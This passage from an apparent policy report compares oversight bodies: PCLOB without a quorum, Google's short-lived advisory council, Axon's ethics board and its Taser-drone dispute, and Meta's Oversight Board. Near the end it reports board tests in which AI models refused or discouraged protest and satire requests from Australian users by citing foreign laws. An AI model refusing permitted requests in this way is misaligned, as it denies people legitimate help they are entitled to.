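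The board's lack of power thus helps LeBlanc's constitutional argument but weakens his statutory one, because courts have inferred protection from removal mainly for officials who judge disputes. Even some of those officials have now lost their protection. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld Trump's dismissal of members of two boards that rule on employment disputes, even though their statutes explicitly protected them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

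Congress could make its intentions clear by adding one sentence to PCLOB's statute. The courts would then have to decide the constitutional question directly.

### What the board does without a quorum

The board has lacked a quorum before, at times for several years, according to The Record. In October 2024, three months before the dismissals, it adopted rules for operating without one, and its staff have continued to publish reports under them. Williams told a conference in February 2025 that the board was "open for business", according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a speech by Williams to National Security Agency staff, an op-ed on counterterrorism and a forum on "debanking".

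The most disputed work from this period is an April 2026 staff report on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including messages Americans send them. It was due to expire that month unless Congress renewed it. PCLOB staff concluded that the programme was valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). They also warned that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) might miss threats by searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

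The decline could mean that agents had become too cautious, as the staff feared, or that most of the earlier searches had been unnecessary. The FBI has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and for people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020. A full board could have debated which explanation was right, and members who disagreed with the staff could have put their objections on record.

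Critics focused on who had issued the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a BethCLOB report", and Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it". These criticisms don't show that the staff were wrong, and a board spokesperson pointed out that the board had adopted the staff's rules while it had a quorum. But an oversight board's report to Congress carries weight partly because members with different views have agreed on it or explained why they could not, which is impossible with a single member.

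PCLOB's staff can only publish, whereas FERC's staff had authority to hold back rate changes while FERC lacked a quorum in 2017. Surveillance programmes continue whether or not the board has reviewed them, so intelligence agencies have no reason to press for new members. Others depend on the board's work. For example, under a data agreement between the United States and the European Union, the board reviews each year whether US intelligence agencies are following certain limits on surveillance.

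The board has also postponed a decision about its own use of AI. In its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it reported that it used no AI covered by the federal rules and would re-evaluate the matter once it had a quorum. The delay probably has little effect, since the board had no plans to use such systems.

Losing a quorum has the opposite effect when the law requires a board's approval. By law, the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, "may only be appointed or removed" with the approval of a majority of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board. In January 2025 Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members. That July, while the board lacked a quorum, officials tried to move the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a management post in North Carolina, and they announced his removal after he did not accept. In *Abramowitz v.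 Lake*, the D.C. Circuit held that they could not remove him without the board's approval and that this requirement was constitutional (Pillard, 2026).

The case shows that an approval rule can restrain officials even when the approving body is almost empty. To obtain approval lawfully, the administration would have to fill the seats, with the Senate's consent, and persuade the new members. The case did not concern the president's power to dismiss the board's own members.

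### PCLOB as a model for national security AI

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposed that Congress either extend PCLOB's remit to national security AI systems or create a similar body for them. The government's new guidance on its own use of AI had exempted these systems. It required agencies to manage the risks of other AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to let people challenge decisions made with it.

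Extending PCLOB's remit would not have been enough, because it was already short of staff and money. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security alone. In its history, PCLOB had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments. Only one member had ever served a full six years, partly because the work was part-time, according to the article.

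The article therefore recommended full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and a committee of outside technical advisers. The new body would examine a system from the first decision to use it through later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. It would have access to training data, test results and the models. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the new body about existing and planned systems. That last proposal addresses a problem the West Midlands panel still has, which is that it cannot review a tool nobody has brought to it.

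These recommendations still make sense after 2025, but the article's treatment of independence now looks weaker. It warned mainly that an agency's own civil liberties office might come under the influence of the agency's leaders, and it expected an external board to avoid this. It considered PCLOB's six-year terms about right but did not propose removal protection, a way to fill vacancies or a rule for periods without a quorum. A new body built to this design could within a week lose its ability to act, even if it had excellent access to AI systems.

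Congress could write removal protection into the statute. After *Slaughter*, a body that only reports and advises would have a better chance of keeping that protection than one that can block a system. Congress could also create the new body within the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The president could not then claim its members as subordinates, but intelligence agencies might resist giving congressional staff the access they give PCLOB.

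The Voice of America case suggests another option, a law that bars agencies from using certain high-risk AI systems until the board has approved them. The president might still be able to dismiss the members, but doing so would delay the government's own projects. But useful or urgent systems would also have to wait whenever the board had too few members. Congress could limit these delays by applying the rule to a short list of uses and by allowing temporary exceptions in emergencies, as Oakland does for surveillance technology.

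## Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google and Axon each voluntarily created an outside advisory board and kept every decision for themselves. Members of such a board usually can't argue in court that a statute protects them, as PCLOB members could when President Trump dismissed them, because the company writes the rules and can close the board. Google's board lasted nine days and never met. Axon's board advised the company for four years and changed some of its products before most of the members resigned.

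### Google's eight advisers

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

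- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at a research institute in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an expert in psychology and AI at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing in Hong Kong
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company
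- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

The members of Google's advisory board were to serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The work was unpaid, according to Futurism.

The announcement did not explain how Google had chosen the council's members. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, later listed the criteria the company had described to her. Google wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not, and who would criticise it forcefully but also listen and change their minds. Nobody was supposed to represent a particular group, so the council had no lay members in this report's sense.

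Within days, Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They objected to her views, which they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. The organisers, quoted in Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019), said more than 2,300 employees supported the campaign. Gibbens's appointment revived an older dispute about military uses of Google's AI, according to DIGIT. Acquisti resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him to do this work. Bryson stayed but criticised Google's lack of transparency.

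On April 4 Google closed the council. In a note added to Walker's announcement, the company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to seek outside opinions in other ways.

### What a published selection procedure could have prevented

Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* blamed the way Google had appointed the council's members. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought the public might have reacted differently if Google had explained its criteria. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, said Google had made a huge mistake by not telling members whom they would be working with.

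A published appointment procedure could have prevented some of this. If Google had named its candidates and invited comments before appointing anyone, it would have heard the objections to James while it could still choose someone else. Candidates could have seen the whole list before accepting, and Acquisti might have declined instead of resigning in public. Published criteria could also have shown whether Google wanted James for her experience in government or for her politics. According to the employees' letter, quoted in Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for appointing her said she was there to ensure "diversity of thought".

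But the criteria Bryson described would probably not have excluded James, and Bryson believed Google had assembled the council it wanted. The employees thought some views should disqualify a member, but a company must adopt such a rule before it can use it to select members.

Critics also disagreed about what the council was for. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that it had only one philosopher. Bryson thought that it was not an ethics board and that its members were supposed to know different things. A clearer remit would have helped here more than a better choice of members.

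A selection procedure would not have given the council any power either. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that such a body needs authority to refuse projects, and Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. Google could also close the council at any time. No product launch depended on the council's approval, so Google had little reason to keep it once it became an embarrassment.

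The closure ended a plan, described by Bryson, for the council to spend a full day of its first meeting testing Google's proposed policy on face recognition. She said the people she spoke to at the company seemed deeply worried about the technology.

### The rules of Axon's board

Axon, the largest US producer of police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board's nearest equivalent to a charter was a list of six operating principles, all of them promises by Axon. These included letting the board discuss any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering the idea, and explaining its algorithms, training data and security measures. The principles set no quorum, voting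 rule or deadline, and did not require Axon to respond to advice.

In 2019 Axon's board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists, a police chief and a sheriff. Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them. Those members suggested later additions, and the existing board approved them. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, so a member who attended both received $15,000 a year. It also covered travel expenses. Some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

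Meetings usually lasted two days. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, and other staff regularly joined the discussions. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, managed the board's agenda and drafted its papers, and received $20,000 from Axon towards its costs. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member.

Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined to join. In April 2018 about 40 organisations wrote to the new board that its work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. Some advocates also disliked the non-disclosure agreements that members had to sign. Members could discuss a technology once Axon made it public, but not products the company dropped. In exchange, they got good access to information. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never failed to provide information it asked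 for. Oakland's commissioners, by contrast, had to struggle for police records.

### Face recognition on body cameras

In its first major advice, in June 2019, the board said face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people.

Members had worked through three uses that seemed relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a most-wanted list. Each proved more complicated. Asking for a driver's consent, for example, is a weak safeguard because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. The right balance between false matches and missed matches also varied. For a missing person, police might accept more false matches to avoid overlooking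 someone. With a most-wanted list, a false match could lead an officer to expect violence from an innocent person.

Axon followed the advice. In a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Smith accepted that the technology had technical limitations and raised "serious ethical concerns". Axon probably gave up little at the time. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not support continuous scanning throughout a shift.

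The advice was also conditional. At a minimum, the board wanted much greater accuracy and equal performance across races, genders and other groups. It expected to reconsider the question as the technology improved.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range without putting an officer in danger. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board examined only this use, for more than a year. The board designed the safest pilot it could, then voted on whether Axon should run it.

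The pilot would have ruled out lethal and autonomous weapons. The Taser would have stayed locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and police policy. Police would also have needed permission from elected legislators, a condition one member opposed.

Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of firearms.

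In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The four members who supported it thought the safeguards were sufficient, given that US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority agreed that the device could save lives but did not trust the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies to use it properly. They argued that departments often fail to enforce their own policies and that officers dismissed by one agency find work at another. Members also worried that competitors would follow Axon into the market with fewer safeguards.

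Published accounts differ on the board's size. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts 13 members, and Schuett and colleagues count 11. The former members' report gives 12, which matches the vote total.

On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had recently killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's executives suggested storing the drones in school ceilings. A remote operator could launch them and use the school's cameras to find the attacker. The board had never assessed this use and learned of the plan only shortly before the announcement. Friedman "begged" Smith to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

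Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected this time because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and because they considered the plan harmful and unrealistic. Axon paused the project, and the board soon disbanded.

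Axon said it wanted to start a conversation. According to Police Magazine, Smith described the school drone as "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date in the announcement only expressed what might be possible. But the principles published in 2019 covered technologies the company was still considering, so the board should have had a chance to discuss even an early idea.

### The replacement council and the Edmonton trial

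In late 2022 Axon announced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. It reviews a limited number of products each year, helps train product managers and advises on the needs of communities, according to Axon's *EEAC Kickoff 2024* (2024). Axon had promised to bring the old board any new technology with substantial ethical risks, though that board could not review everything either. The new council's members are community leaders and academics who work with communities in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their inclusion partly answers the criticism civil rights groups made in 2018, but the council's narrower remit makes it easier for a controversial product to go unreviewed.

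Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or otherwise high-risk, and 724 more with serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight, and were not told about matches during their shifts. Staff were to analyse the results later.

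Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so it is doubtful that the technology met the old board's condition of equal performance across races. A field trial can test this, but it also exposes the public to the technology.

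Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, supported a pilot in principle but objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and local legislators to debate the technology before police used it. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial. In April 2026 Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the programme was probably the riskiest use of algorithmic surveillance she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

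Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In October, Axon (2026) announced a camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. It said officers could use the camera to capture licences and documents and get information without looking away from the person in front of them.

### Whether Axon's board was ethics washing

Critics of corporate ethics boards often accuse companies of "ethics washing", using a board or a set of principles to gain credibility without accepting real limits. Google's council closed too early to show whether this was true of it. The council had no power to refuse anything, but Bryson's account suggests that at least some staff wanted serious criticism.

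Axon's board offers a better test, since it lasted long enough for the company to follow or reject its advice. The members who resigned believed the board had led Axon to give up things it wanted, which a board kept only for show would not have done. They said their work had led Axon to keep face recognition out of its products and withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media, and had influenced its support for laws controlling licence-plate readers. Members may overestimate their own influence, but they made these claims in a statement condemning the company, when they had little reason to flatter it.

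The social media tool is probably stronger evidence of the board's influence than face recognition, because Axon withdrew something it had already developed. The non-disclosure agreements make a full count of the board's successes impossible, because members could not discuss any product they persuaded Axon to drop before the public heard of it.

The drone dispute shows the limit of the board's influence. Axon gave the board information, time and money for research, then ignored its advice when Smith wanted to respond publicly to a school shooting. The board's advice had changed Axon's products, so it would be unfair to call the whole four years ethics washing. But the board's reputation also helped Axon, and a customer or investor could easily have mistaken past cooperation for a guarantee that it would continue.

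### Resignation as a sanction

An advisory board cannot fine a company or block a product, but its members can resign publicly. In Bovens's terms, the bad publicity is a consequence the company faces for its conduct. The resignations seemed to work at Axon, which paused the drone project in response. Other pressure contributed. The EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, also thanked people who had criticised the plan on social media.

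The effect of the resignations did not last. The Markup reported that by January 2023 Smith was trying to persuade teachers, officials and the public to accept armed drones, and that Axon later bought a company that makes military drones. The nine board members had already resigned, so they could not use that protest again. The two Oakland commissioners who left over Flock cameras in 2025 had no more lasting success.

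Resignation also removes the members most likely to object. The nine who left Axon's board were academics, advocates and an AI policy researcher. The former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone, according to Smith's account in *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*. If Axon had kept the board going with the three remaining members, it would probably have received more favourable advice.

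At least one of the nine members who resigned had supported the pilot, since only eight had voted against it. Members who disagreed about armed drones could still agree that Axon should have consulted them.

Members who leave also lose their access to the company. As a board member, Friedman could ask Axon's engineers detailed questions and get answers. Three years later, he was asking through the press for the company's face recognition test results.

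A credible threat to resign might therefore achieve more than resigning. Members could agree in advance which breaches would make them leave, and secure the right to publish their reasons. The nine could explain their vote on ION partly because Axon had already made the project public. If the company had developed it quietly, their non-disclosure agreements would have restricted what they could reveal.

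Giving the board binding power would make it less reliant on resignations. Smith argued against this because a board with "governing rights" would need more members with "pro-public safety views", which he thought would defeat its purpose. He has a point, since a company risks little by appointing critics it is free to ignore. But he assumes that the company should keep control of the board's membership. Members of Axon's board had already begun to nominate and approve new colleagues, and Meta later agreed by contract to be bound by an outside board's decisions.

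## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to comply with its Oversight Board's rulings, but only on whether a particular post should stay up or come down. Google and Axon kept the right to ignore their outside advisers. Most of the board's cases concern ordinary posts, but it has also ruled on altered videos. Some members now want a role in overseeing AI companies.

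### From Meta's money to the members

In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, put two legal bodies between itself and the board. One is a trust, which holds the money. The other is a Delaware company, whose rules are in the Oversight Board's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023). It employs the staff and signs a contract with each member. In its current bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) sets out who appoints and who pays at each step:

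| Body | Who chooses its people | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Meta selects three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee | Meta |
| Company | The individual trustees automatically become managers, alongside the board's co-chairs | The trust |
| Board | Members vote on candidates, and the individual trustees, acting as managers, appoint or reject them | The company |

Meta's payments to the trust are irrevocable, so the company cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes. Schuett and colleagues recommended this kind of indirect funding for AI ethics boards. The first corporate trustee was a professional trust company, Brown Brothers Harriman, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

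Meta still has some influence over membership because it selects the trustees who confirm every new member. It also helped recruit the first members, and in 2024 it had "an active role" in screening and selection, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024). Under the 2025 bylaws, a committee of board members finds candidates.

A member can lose their seat during a term only for breaking the code of conduct, never for how they ruled. This protects members strongly, but the code is broad. It covers any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", and it disqualifies anyone who takes part in a lawsuit against Meta. Brian Hofer sued Oakland while serving on its privacy commission, but an Oversight Board member who sued Meta could not expect to keep their seat.

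The bylaws let Meta change the article on its own duties after consulting the board, if the managers consent. But two-thirds of the board's members must agree before Meta can remove a power that the article has given them.

### How a case reaches a ruling

The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026), half the number planned in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). The charter limits members to three terms of three years each (Oversight Board, 2023). Members are experts in fields such as free expression, safety and privacy, and the bylaws reserve no seats for lay members.

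The bylaws do require geographic balance, and members should come from seven regions: the United States and Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Central and South Asia, and Asia Pacific and Oceania. If a region has no member, the board can keep working but must fill the gap within six months. This rule is less strict than the one for IRBs, which must stop voting when no nonscientist is present.

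A meeting of the whole board needs a majority of all members for a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. With 20 members, 11 make a quorum and six of them can pass a motion. If each member attended independently with probability 0.7, as in the earlier examples, the chance of a quorum would be 95%. Members can attend remotely but cannot vote by proxy.

Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post must first use up Meta's own appeals, and then has 15 days to apply to the board. Meta can exclude cases on legal grounds. Staff prepare a shortlist, and a committee of board members chooses cases from it. The committee aims for consensus but needs only a simple majority, according to the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). Meta can also refer cases, but the board may decline them.

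A standard case goes to a panel of five. The staff assign members at random where possible, but at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. All five must take part and vote, so a panel cannot tie. If a member cannot attend, the bylaws allow the panel to reschedule or replace them.

The panel drafts a decision that includes any dissenting views, and the whole board reviews the draft. A majority of the board can send the case to a new panel. The board withholds the panellists' names for their safety, so outsiders cannot see how individual members vote.

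The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing the selection. Meta then has seven days to act. A standard case can therefore take six months within these limits, which is too slow for a post about next week's election. In urgent cases, the panel has at most 30 days and does not need a vote of the full board. Meta decides what happens to a post until the board rules, and its decision stands in every case the board does not select.

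### Which decisions bind Meta

A ruling on a post binds Meta unless complying could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical means.

The board can add recommendations on Meta's policies to its decisions, and Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion on a wider question. Meta must respond publicly to both within 60 days, but neither is binding. The board's decisions on single posts are binding, but its influence on policy is roughly that of Axon's purely advisory board, except that Meta has to reply.

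*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, argues that even the board's supposedly binding rulings "technically bind no one" and that the board exists "at the whim of its creator". No statute requires Meta to follow the rulings, which depend on commitments it chose to make. But Meta would find it hard to break those commitments quietly, because the board publishes its decisions and people can often check whether a post is still up.

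The board has less power to obtain information. Meta must provide what the board reasonably requires to decide a case, but Meta itself can decide that a request goes beyond that, and it can also refuse for technical, legal or privacy reasons. If the board disagrees with a refusal, no independent party settles the dispute.

### An altered video and Meta's AI labels

In 2023 a Facebook user posted an edited seven-second video of President Joe Biden with his adult granddaughter. In the original footage, he placed an "I Voted" sticker on her chest. The edited version repeated that moment so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. Another user reported the video and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the board.

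The board took the case in October 2023 and ruled in February 2024, about a month later than its 90-day target. It agreed that the video could stay up, because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that used AI to make people appear to say things they had not said. This video was made with ordinary editing and showed someone appearing to do something they had not done.

The board thought the rule made little sense, since viewers can be misled either way. It recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio and to content showing people doing things they didn't do, regardless of how the material was made. It also recommended that Meta label altered media instead of removing it when the post broke no other rule.

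Meta responded that April by announcing that it would put "Made with AI" labels on a wider range of videos, images and audio from May, and that from July it would stop removing media solely because someone had manipulated it. It later changed the label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photos with minor edits.

The board's criticism led to the new labelling rules, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, from the technology site Engadget. Meta was already working on ways to detect AI images, so the board was probably not the only cause. The binding ruling in this case changed nothing because the video stayed up, but the board's non-binding recommendations helped change Meta's policy.

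In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake, a realistic fake video, of a local politician. The board ordered the video removed for hate speech against refugees, so the decision did not depend on the use of AI. In September 2026 the board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

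### Counting the results

Engadget reported that in a little over five years, the board received millions of requests and published more than 200 decisions on specific disputes. Even if it received only two million requests, it decided about one for every 10,000. The board therefore cannot correct most of Meta's mistakes directly, and its influence depends on whether its few decisions change how Meta handles other cases.

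Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). These responses include refusals, so the figure does not show how many recommendations Meta followed.

The usual figure for Meta's response to the board's recommendations is 75%, but sources describe it differently. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of them. Engadget attributes the figure to the board and describes it as the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. By Engadget's definition, a recommendation counts as a success even if Meta followed it only in part or has only promised to follow it. Small wording changes and new policies also count equally.

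The board and Meta both benefit from a high number, so evidence of what changed for users would be more convincing. Meta's report includes one example. After advice from the board, Meta improved the notices that tell users when it has removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. According to Meta, notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The rate at which the board overturns Meta's decisions is a poor measure of how well either performs. The board chooses significant and difficult cases, so the rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong in general. The board also issues summary decisions in cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. Counting these cases raises the overturn rate, even though Meta no longer defended its original decisions.

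Meta has not acted on some of the board's important recommendations. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed, but none that showed whether its enforcement worked. By then Meta had wrongly taken action against an account of the US protest movement No Kings and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election.

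### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an overhaul of the company's content rules. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed hate speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and would remove them only if users reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

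Meta did not consult the board. The bylaws allow Meta to ask for an advisory opinion but do not require it to. Axon, by contrast, had promised to discuss new ideas with its own board, so the members who resigned could cite a broken promise.

That April the board objected that Meta had made the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not said whether it had first studied their effect on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta study whether the changes would do more harm in some countries than others and report every six months on Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced fact-checking in the United States.

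The board's response to the new approach was mixed. It let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered the company to remove posts containing racist slurs, according to *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, an article in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. Meta welcomed the rulings that allowed speech and did not comment on the others.

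Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others had urged the members to resign together. The coalition thought Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight. The board carried on, and its members had more reason to stay than Axon's did, because they could still make Meta restore or remove a post. But by staying, they may also give the impression that an outside body checked Meta's new policies, when the board saw them only after Meta had made them.

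### Single posts and the systems behind them

The bylaws let users appeal decisions about individual posts, photos, videos and comments. Users cannot challenge how widely Meta's ranking system spread a post, or a product feature that encourages abuse. The board also cannot review private messages, WhatsApp or Marketplace. These limits matter because the ranking system affects what billions of people see, while a ruling usually affects one post and its close copies.

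The board replies that individual cases reveal larger problems. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, its co-chair Paolo Carozza said its work covers both consequential decisions and "the systemic issues that often compound or underlie them". The Biden video supports this view, since a dispute over seven seconds of footage exposed a badly written rule.

The board's remit has also grown beyond individual posts. In June 2026 it ruled for the first time on permanent account bans and called for a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Meta had also asked it how to introduce a product feature, Community Notes, outside the United States.

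Still, the board cannot tell from a single case how often an automated system makes the same mistake. It needs data from Meta, and the dispute over election figures shows how long getting it can take. The problem will grow as Meta replaces human moderators with AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board accepted that AI could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. It asked Meta to assess the new systems, publish its findings and accept independent oversight of the change, but it cannot delay a system until Meta does so.

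### Funding until 2028

Meta put $130 million into the trust when it created the board and later added $150 million, according to the Oversight Board.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. These people said that staff expected more layoffs, that Meta was referring fewer cases, and that it might stop funding the board after 2028.

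In May, Meta announced additional money to keep the board running through 2028. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) says the exact amount was not disclosed, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts it at $13 million. That is less than a tenth of the earlier $150 million contribution, although it adds to money already in the trust.

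Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't punish the board by taking back money it has already paid, but it can wait for the money to run out. As 2028 approaches, members may worry about how their rulings will affect the next payment, even if nobody at Meta mentions it. A contract that required Meta to always keep several years' funding in the trust would reduce this pressure.

### The attempt to oversee AI companies

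The board has looked for new clients among AI companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta. It needs Meta's consent to change its governing documents, and talks on this began in autumn 2025. Engadget reported that Meta had not agreed by April 2026. Meta had previously accepted changes that allowed the trust to fund a separate body for settling content disputes in Europe, but AI developers compete with Meta. Board members have also received confidential briefings on Meta's systems, and Meta may not want them to take that knowledge to a rival.

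The board has started its own research. In July 2026 it published tests of ten AI models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). Researchers in Australia asked the models for protest materials and political satire about different governments. The models were more likely to advise against protest when the government being criticized restricted speech. They often cited that government's laws as a reason to refuse, although those laws did not apply in Australia.

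Carozza called this "censorship by proxy". The refusals might instead have been meant to protect users who could face arrest, but that would not justify refusing someone in Australia who faced no such risk. The board suggested that AI companies disclose government requests that affect their models' output. None of the companies had to reply, and by then no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

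The board's members continue to argue for outside oversight of AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member to consider what such oversight would require. In October the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). The members have an obvious interest in finding new work, but they also have rare experience of reviewing a technology company's decisions from outside. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that AI companies should copy the practice of publishing decisions and the company's response. It also credits Anthropic, which has its own governance trust, with doing more than many competitors to make itself accountable.

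The board's binding power would be harder to copy. A company can restore or delete a social media post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so an order to withdraw one answer would achieve little unless the developer also changed the model or its instructions. Meta has never agreed to be bound on changes of that kind. Even its own chatbot's answers appear to be outside the board's normal remit, because the bylaws define the content it reviews as "created by users".

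## Boards with formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Meta, have given legal power over the company itself to people who are meant to be independent of investors. At OpenAI, the directors of a nonprofit can replace the entire board of the business, and a committee of those directors can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust with seats for five trustees can elect most of the company's directors. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, mainly handles money. The powers at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to use than the Oversight Board's, because dismissing a chief executive or delaying a model can harm a company far more than restoring a post.

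### Whether directors and trustees are civilians

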